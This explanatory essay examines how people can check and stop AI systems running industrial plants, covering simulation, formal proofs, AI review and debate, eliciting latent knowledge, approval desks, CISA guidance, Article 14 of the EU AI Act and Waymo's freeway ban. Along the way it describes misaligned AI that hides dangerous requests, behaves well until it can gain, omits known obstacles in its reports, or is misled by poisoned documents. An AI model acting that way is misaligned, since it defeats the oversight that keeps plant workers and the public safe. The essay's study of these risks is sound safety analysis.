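A safety controller checks one command at a time, and only against hazards that somebody has written down. It doesn't check whether the plant should exist, so the same program would keep a tank from overflowing just as well in a nerve-agent factory as in a fertiliser plant.

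### Simulating the whole plant

Engineers can test how a plan would affect the rest of a site by using a digital twin, a computer model of the machines, materials and orders that they update to match the real plant. In January 2026, the German industrial company Siemens and the chipmaker Nvidia said they aimed to build the world's first fully AI-driven, adaptive factories, starting with Siemens' electronics plant in Erlangen. In October, Siemens presented tools that the two companies had been testing in live production there.

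One of the tools plans production. When new orders arrive, an AI agent draws up several schedules and shows the planners how each would perform on set measures. Innovation Post's *Siemens, processi più efficienti e flessibili con l'AI e i digital twin* reports that the plant then tests the proposals on a digital twin of the entire site before using them. A person makes the final choice in dialogue with the agents, according to cash.ch's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatisieren*. The companies put the possible cost saving at up to 20 per cent, but this best-case figure measures the quality of the schedules and doesn't show how many bad ones the tests stop.

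The human planner may not remain part of this process. Siemens lists among its goals "autonomous digital twins" that optimise operations without human intervention. The twin would then be the main remaining check on the agent's schedule before the factory follows it, so its errors would matter much more.

People can also simulate a factory before building it, when rejecting a plan costs least. Alexander Levi's *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* describes how BMW and Nvidia built a digital twin of BMW's future plant in Debrecen, Hungary, which specialists used to test equipment placement, the robots' work and logistics before production started. This kind of test can reveal a bottleneck or two robots that would collide, but it misses anything the model leaves out.

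A simulator can be useful without copying every detail. When Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, the hardest part to model was the ball's contact with the paddle's soft rubber. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs. This worked well enough for the robot to play against people, though nobody had certified how large the error could be. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between simulation and reality can never be fully closed.

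That gap matters most when an AI searches a simulator for the best plan. Siemens describes using AI to simulate hundreds of possible factory layouts to find the most efficient one. Suppose 200 layouts are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each one's output is typically off by 5 per cent in either direction. On average, the top-ranked layout will look nearly 14 per cent better than it is, because the search picks the layout the simulator overestimates most. The owner can correct for this by testing that layout in a simulator built by other people. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the false advantage disappears.

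Checking a plan in two simulators does not remove the risk of error if the same AI wrote both. Language models can now write simulators from a plain-language description. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compares the simulators that two language models wrote from the same description of a robot arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. Automatic checks can find probabilities that don't add up to one, or situations that the simulator can never reach, but a simulator can pass these checks and still be wrong about the world.

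Somebody also has to choose what to simulate. The ammonia plant's engineer would learn nothing about the relief valve from a thousand simulated days of ordinary production, because the valve would never open. The engineer has to simulate a fire or a blocked pipe, using the opening pressure from the valve's datasheet.

### Proof relative to a model of the world

Simulation tests a plan in one situation after another. A proof can cover every situation that a model allows. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that developers of powerful AI should have to supply something like one. Their approach has three parts, which the tank can illustrate:

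- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. With the valve open, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute. With it closed, the level doesn't rise.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The level must never exceed 10 metres.
- A verifier produces evidence, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the tank, this is the short argument about 9 metres.

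People can use an AI to find a proof that a plan meets its specification without having to trust the AI. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines, written by people, can check it. If a misaligned AI submitted a false proof, the checker would reject it. When no full proof is available, the verifier might instead establish that the chance of the plan breaking the specification is below, say, 1 per cent.

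The guarantee holds only as far as the world model does. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that satisfies the specification in the model for n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong on any given day would guarantee only a 69 per cent chance of a safe year. To guarantee 99 per cent, the daily chance of error would have to be below about 1 in 36,000.

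Critics doubt that anyone can build a world model accurate enough to prove that a plan is safe. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points to the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to rule out certain faults in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a proof, somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world.

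*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be vague and still be true. The tank model only sets a ceiling on how fast the level can rise, which is enough for the proof even though it doesn't predict the level. Engineers can model people the same way, by listing everything an operator might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. A longer list is more likely to cover what the operator actually does, but it also makes the proof harder to find.

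Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But that would show only that an accurate model can exist, perhaps inside a neural network where no engineer can read it.

Writing the specification can also be difficult. It is easy to require that the pressure never exceed the vessel's design pressure, but requiring that the plant not harm its neighbours takes a definition of harm. A measurable substitute for harm can fail once an AI optimises for it. For example, an AI required to keep chimney emissions below a limit could comply by letting the gas escape somewhere else.

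The critics are right about guarantees for everything a powerful AI might do, but their objection is much weaker against narrow claims. A reader of Dickson's essay pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, and that proving this doesn't require simulating a body. At the ammonia plant, a proof about pressures could let the engineer check a page or two of assumptions, including the opening pressure of every relief valve, instead of searching 161 files for their consequences.

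### ARIA's change of course

The best-funded attempt to put this into practice has moved away from physical plants for now. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, and it used its second funding call to look for uses in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

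Late in 2025, ARIA dropped plans to spend £18 million on machine learning and moved the money into mathematical tools. It then cancelled the next call for physical applications but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, and that developers had openly released the kind of high-risk system the agency had hoped they might hold back.

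The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme will build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and will apply them to cybersecurity first. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that engineers have formally verified, is a good precedent for using proofs in cybersecurity. It held up when expert attackers targeted the systems running it, including a helicopter with people on board.

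Ammann still lists industrial process control and electricity dispatch as possible uses, but the programme ends in late 2027. By then, a plant owner is more likely to get verified software for a controller than a proof about the chemistry it controls. Ammann also expects people's work to shift towards specifications and assumptions, since machines can check the rest.

### Review by other AI systems

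Many questions about a plan are too imprecise to settle with a proof. People need judgement to decide whether a market forecast is sensible or a new process is worth trying, and they may not have the time or knowledge to judge well. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the general problem, scalable oversight, as rewarding AI systems correctly for behaviour that people can't efficiently judge. One answer is to have other AI systems review the plan.

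How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad plans. If their errors are independent, both miss 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same plans, both miss 10 per cent and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, with a correlation ρ between their errors, both miss

0.01 + 0.09ρ

of the bad plans, which is 5.5 per cent when ρ is one half.

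Owners usually can't tell how much two reviewers' errors overlap just by looking at the reviewers, and engineers couldn't tell with separately written programs either. But owners can measure the overlap for known faults by planting bad plans. If they plant 200 and each reviewer misses 20, independent reviewers should share about two misses. If they share 15, the owners have a strong reason to replace one of them.

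Copies of a single model are unlikely to check each other's work independently. In *rTaste* (2026), researchers had each AI model propose cheap experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a research team. The teams' proposals were not measurably better on average. An AI reviewer may also favour work like its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people rated as equally good. An owner who asks the planning model to compare its own plan with an engineer's may therefore get a biased comparison.

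### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured review in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a person, who decides which made the better case. The person doesn't have to examine the whole plan, because each side has a reason to point out the other's weakest claim.

Suppose an AI estimates that a plant will cost $300 million, the sum of 1,024 items, and an opposing AI argues that the total is too low. The first AI splits the list in half and gives a subtotal for each half. The opponent picks the half it disputes, and the first AI splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds, one item is left, and a person compares it with the supplier's quote.

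This works when the mistake is in one place. If every item is 3 per cent too low, the total is $9 million short but no single item looks clearly wrong. The method also fails if neither system has noticed the mistake, so two debaters that tend to miss the same mistakes are no better than two reviewers that do.

In experiments, debate between AI systems has helped most clearly when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read. After a debate between AI systems that could quote verified passages, people answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker AI models as judges, found mixed results on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. An engineer reviewing a plant is closer to this second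 situation, usually having all the files but lacking the time or skill to interpret them. Quotations from a datasheet could still help if the engineer can check them against the original.

### Whether AI systems can judge a proposal

Reviewing research proposals is a fair test of this kind of judgement, because nobody yet knows how the work will turn out. In *TASTE*, published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) present such a test. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all judged with confidence, and the two scores in each pair differ by at least two points.

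The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of the pairs of proposals, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and nearly all the scores were statistically close to chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Fable did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how well each one answered it.

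These scores may understate what the models can do. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The reader also suggested that Fable had done very little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers had talked to each other, while each model worked alone. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

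Agreement among the experts was only about 53 per cent before discussion, and reached 68 per cent afterwards for the judgements they felt strongly about. An owner with several human reviewers could easily copy this procedure by collecting each reviewer's opinion separately and then having the reviewers argue.

Models may also judge plans too favourably. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise flawed methods in machine-learning proposals, found a persistent bias towards optimism. A reviewer with this bias will approve bad plans more often than it rejects good ones, and approving a bad plan is the worse mistake when the plan could kill people.

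AI can still help review an ammonia plant. A model can compare the opening pressure of every valve on the site with the design pressure of its vessel, and each comparison has a definite answer. But the evidence is against relying on a model's opinion of whether an unfamiliar process is a good idea.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

Outside reviewers may lack information that the planning system has. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of getting an AI to reveal such information. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, while its owners see a diamond on the screen.

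The tank with the stuck gauge works the same way. Suppose the gauge sticks at 8 metres and the pumps run at full power for another ten minutes. The liquid is now at the 10-metre limit, but the control room's screen still shows 8. The AI also receives measurements of pump power and flow, so it may have calculated the true level. That knowledge would be latent, meaning it is somewhere in the network's calculations but not in its output.

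Engineers could train an extra part of the network, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the level below 10 metres?", using cases in which they know the answer. A reporter would get all of these cases right if it gave the AI's own conclusion about the tank, but also if it predicted what an engineer looking at the screen would believe. These two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the screen misleads the engineer, who then can't supply the correct answer for training. More cases with known answers therefore don't help to tell them apart, just as more successes can't distinguish a sound system from a conditional one.

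Engineers can jam some gauges on purpose and train the reporter on those cases too, but it might still misreport faults that nobody thought to stage. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, but they found a counterexample to each of their proposals.

Experiments with existing models are more encouraging. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer, even for questions harder than those they were trained on. But the questions had known answers, and the researchers had created the fault themselves.

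Newer tools called activation oracles are language models that answer questions in plain words about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a weakness in them. Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it shared with its base model but caught the other one. Twenty further models, each trained to keep a secret word, showed the same pattern. An owner would therefore want an oracle built from a different model, or at least from one they have separate reason to trust.

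Developers haven't solved even the easier problem of getting models to disclose information unprompted. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. An AI planner with that tendency could produce an ammonia plant design without mentioning a problem it had already found.

Even an honest reporter would need to be asked the right question. If a tank were full but its gauge read 8 metres, an engineer who asked only for the gauge reading would get a true answer without learning that the tank was full. Asking whether the liquid was below 10 metres would reveal this.

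## Keeping the power to refuse and to stop

An engineer who learns that the tank is full also needs to be able to stop the pumps. Whether they can depends on how the owner has organised the work, which the owner usually decides long before anything goes wrong.

### What a refusal needs

A refusal counts only if it changes what happens next. The person refusing needs some information from sources other than the AI, time to read it, and enough skill to recognise a fault. They need the authority to say no and protection from punishment for saying it. They also need a workable alternative, because a manager who can choose only between the AI's schedule and an idle factory will accept a fairly bad schedule.

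Having most of these is not enough. The ammonia plant's engineer may be skilled and have both pressures on file, but with only one afternoon to review 161 files, they will probably miss the relief valve. An operator who loses a bonus for every hour of lost production will hesitate to press the stop button.

Protection from punishment matters because even a sensible operator will often stop the plant unnecessarily. In the earlier example of a very reliable AI, the operator could be right to stop work over every disagreement, even though 11 out of 12 stoppages would be unnecessary. If the owner disciplines operators for those 11, they are unlikely to stop work the one time it is necessary.

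### An approval desk with 500 requests

Suppose a company lets AI agents run most of a plant but requires an employee to approve each of their requests. The employee gets 500 requests in an eight-hour shift, which leaves

28,800 seconds ÷ 500 = 57.6 seconds

for each one, without a break. That is enough to see whether a purchase is within budget, but not to go through a pressure calculation. If five of the requests need half an hour each, the other 495 get 40 seconds.

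The employee has the authority to refuse, but most of the other conditions are not met. Nearly all the information the employee has is the AI's own summary. The requests cover everything from spare parts to reactor temperatures, and few people could judge them all. Each refusal holds up a crew waiting for an answer, and the employee has no other plan to offer.

If a proper check takes ten minutes, the employee can check 48 requests in a shift. If those 48 were chosen at random, about nine in ten of the bad requests would get through, even if every check were accurate. Checking all 500 would take eleven people, while a competitor might use only one. A cheaper improvement is to have automatic limits handle the small requests and send the employee the 48 that could do the most damage. The AI shouldn't choose those 48, because a misaligned system would have an incentive to rank its most dangerous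 request near the bottom.

In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which an operator's approval fails to protect an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with the documents that the operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information, so they would agree if the operator compared them.

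### Interlocks, fallback and practice

An interlock works without anyone noticing a problem or staying in practice, but it can still become less protective as the owner comes to depend on the AI. Say an interlock shuts down a compressor at 100 bar. Staff used to run the compressor at 85, but the AI finds that 97 is more profitable. Small disturbances now trip the interlock, and each trip loses a day's production, so somebody proposes raising the limit to 103. The equipment may well be able to handle 103, but nobody would have proposed the change if the compressor were still running at 85.

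Another safeguard is to hand the plant back to conventional automation, as Google's operators could do with their cooling systems. This works only while the older controller can still handle the load. Suppose a data centre's old controller can remove 10 megawatts of heat, and an AI can remove 12 with the same equipment. The owner then fills the building with computers that give off 11.5 megawatts. The owner can still switch back to the old controller, but would first have to turn off about 13 per cent of the computers, which is expensive.

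If the automation fails too, people have to run the plant by hand. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They don't estimate how quickly this happens, but crews could get little practice. If the AI hands back control for two hours a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew gets an average of two hours' practice in five years, all of it during a fault.

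Planned days of running a plant without the AI cost relatively little. If the AI saves the plant $1 million a year, running without it one day in 30 gives up about $33,000. These days also show whether the old controls still work. They prepare workers only for ordinary conditions, so workers would need a simulator to rehearse serious faults. If the plant can no longer run without the AI, the owner can't hold practice days.

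Owners can also extend an AI's authority in stages, from advice to control within a narrow range and then a wider one. California does this with driverless cars. A manufacturer has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For ordinary cars, each stage requires at least 50,000 miles. By the rule of three, a failure rate of one every 17,000 miles would still be plausible after 50,000 miles without a failure, which is one reason the manufacturer also has to submit a structured safety case.

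Handing over control in stages protects an owner who can still go back to an earlier stage. Each new stage tends to make that harder, because the operators who used to approve every action move to other jobs and nobody maintains the old controller. An AI that plans the plant's budget might recommend both changes. They would save money, so the owner couldn't tell from the recommendation whether the system was misaligned.

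### Stops that cause harm

Cutting the power to a chemical reactor can be more dangerous than leaving it running, because the cooling pumps stop while the reaction goes on producing heat. A safe stop would shut off the feed and keep the cooling running.

Whether a stop is safe can also depend on how recently the crew has practised. Suppose the reactor heats up by 2 degrees a minute without cooling and is 60 degrees below its limit, so the crew has 30 minutes to start the backup cooling by hand. A crew that practises every month takes 20 minutes, but one that last did it years ago takes 40, so the reactor would pass its limit before they got the cooling started.

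People can also do harm by stopping the wrong part of a system, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Where a driverless car stops matters too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's driverless taxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. A stationary car may be safe for its passenger and still block a fire engine. California's new rules therefore let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

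### Guidance for industrial plants

Agencies from seven countries, including CISA, wrote the December 2025 guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

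Owners should set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below a required standard. They should log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines. Testing should begin on test equipment away from the live plant, then move to realistic systems before the AI is used in production. The agencies also suggest training staff to compare the AI's output with other sensors or with what they can see and feel. They suggest negotiating contracts that let the operator turn AI features off; otherwise, the supplier might control whether those features stay on.

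These measures suit a system that makes mistakes. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it had something to gain would meet every performance threshold until then, and the logs would mainly help people work out afterwards what had happened. Comparing its output with readings from independent sensors gives a better chance of catching it in time.

The agencies write in their guidance, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." To help people understand the systems they are responsible for, they recommend asking for AI that documents how it reached a decision, but they call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants. The experiments on over-reliance give some reason to doubt that they are, since explanations often made people more likely to follow wrong advice. The guidance is also voluntary, so an owner can ignore all of it.

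### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law goes further, at least on paper. The current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. They must be able to stop the system "in a safe state", so a button that cut the power to a hot reactor's cooling pumps would not meet the standard.

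Article 14 does well on two of the conditions for refusal, information and the technical means to intervene. It sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't protect someone who stops a plant by mistake. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but it has no such requirement for decisions about a relief valve.

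The rule doesn't apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products or is such a product. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the 2027 date covers critical infrastructure, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

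Many industrial systems may never come under it. The critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so an ammonia plant would have to qualify some other way. The July law also excludes AI used solely to optimise performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An AI that reduces a plant's steam use might therefore be exempt unless someone shows that a wrong setting could burst a pipe.

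The Act will also exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still make theirs comply by August 2030. But a private utility that buys an AI controller in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as the supplier doesn't redesign it.

### Whether required oversight works

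Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee those algorithms. In a 2022 article, he concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies ask. He also argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because having a reviewer reassures people, makes a faulty system easier to adopt, and lets the supplier and the agency avoid blame. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert similarly complained that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

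The approval desk is a good example of what Green criticises. The company can show a regulator that a person approved every request, and the employee who had 58 seconds to decide will take the blame for the bad one. Article 14's mention of automation bias only partly addresses Green's criticism, since knowing about the bias doesn't give the employee more time.

His argument is weaker where people have their own evidence, as British air traffic controllers do. A plant operator with a separate gauge is closer to the controllers' position than someone reading an AI's assessment of a stranger, who may have nothing else to go on.

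Another reply is to ask people to do only the oversight they can manage. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match the form of oversight to the task. No person can balance a grid within milliseconds, so they would leave that to automation within fixed safety limits. During steady operation, a person watches and can take over. While staff restore service after a failure, the system has to wait for a person's approval. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works within them.

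This division is sensible, but it puts people in charge in the situations they have practised least. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information impair judgement, and they call for substantial investment in simulators and exercises.

Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The decision would then go to democratic review. A plant owner could collect some of that evidence by adding 20 bad requests to the approval desk's queue each month, with a safeguard to stop any that get through. If the employee approved 15 of them, the owner would know not to rely on the desk.

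### California's ban on freeway driving

An outside authority can sometimes stop a system when its owner doesn't. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

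Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by pausing freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June. It later resumed the service. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times from 1 October. Three of those entries came on 9 November, three days after the company narrowed its operating limits to avoid closures. Waymo issued a second recall, of about 4,500 cars, after the ban.

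Waymo also claims a good safety record, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That average doesn't show what its cars will do around a crew working behind cones. The DMV judged that specific danger without waiting for an injury.

Several things made the ban workable. The DMV controlled the permit, and California's rules let it restrict where driverless cars go, so it could ban them from freeways without shutting down the whole service. It also had evidence from outside the company, since police officers were at one of the incidents and a video of it had spread online. The cars could still use city streets, and a passenger in a hurry could find a human driver. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that freeway testing could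 continue with trained staff at the wheel.

Waymo also cooperated, and stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Even under these favourable conditions, the ban came almost six months after the May incidents. It will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

### Why a power grid would be harder

A regulator couldn't bar an AI from dispatching electricity as easily as it could bar one from driving on city streets. Dispatch can't pause while somebody fixes the AI, and people can't do the calculations by hand. Switching the AI off could cause the blackout that the regulator was trying to prevent. Other services would fail too, because water pumps, telephones and hospitals need electricity.

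The order would work only if a conventional dispatch program were ready to take over, with current data and staff who had used it recently. A grid that switched to an AI next year would probably still have such a program at first. Ten years later, the program might be missing half the power stations, and the grid might have lines and plants that only the AI could schedule safely.

Regulators could guard against this by requiring the grid operator to keep the older program up to date and hand control to it for an hour every week. If the AI made dispatch 2 per cent cheaper, using the older program for that hour would lose less than a hundredth of the saving. And if the older program began to perform poorly, the regulator would find out while the AI was still there to take over again.
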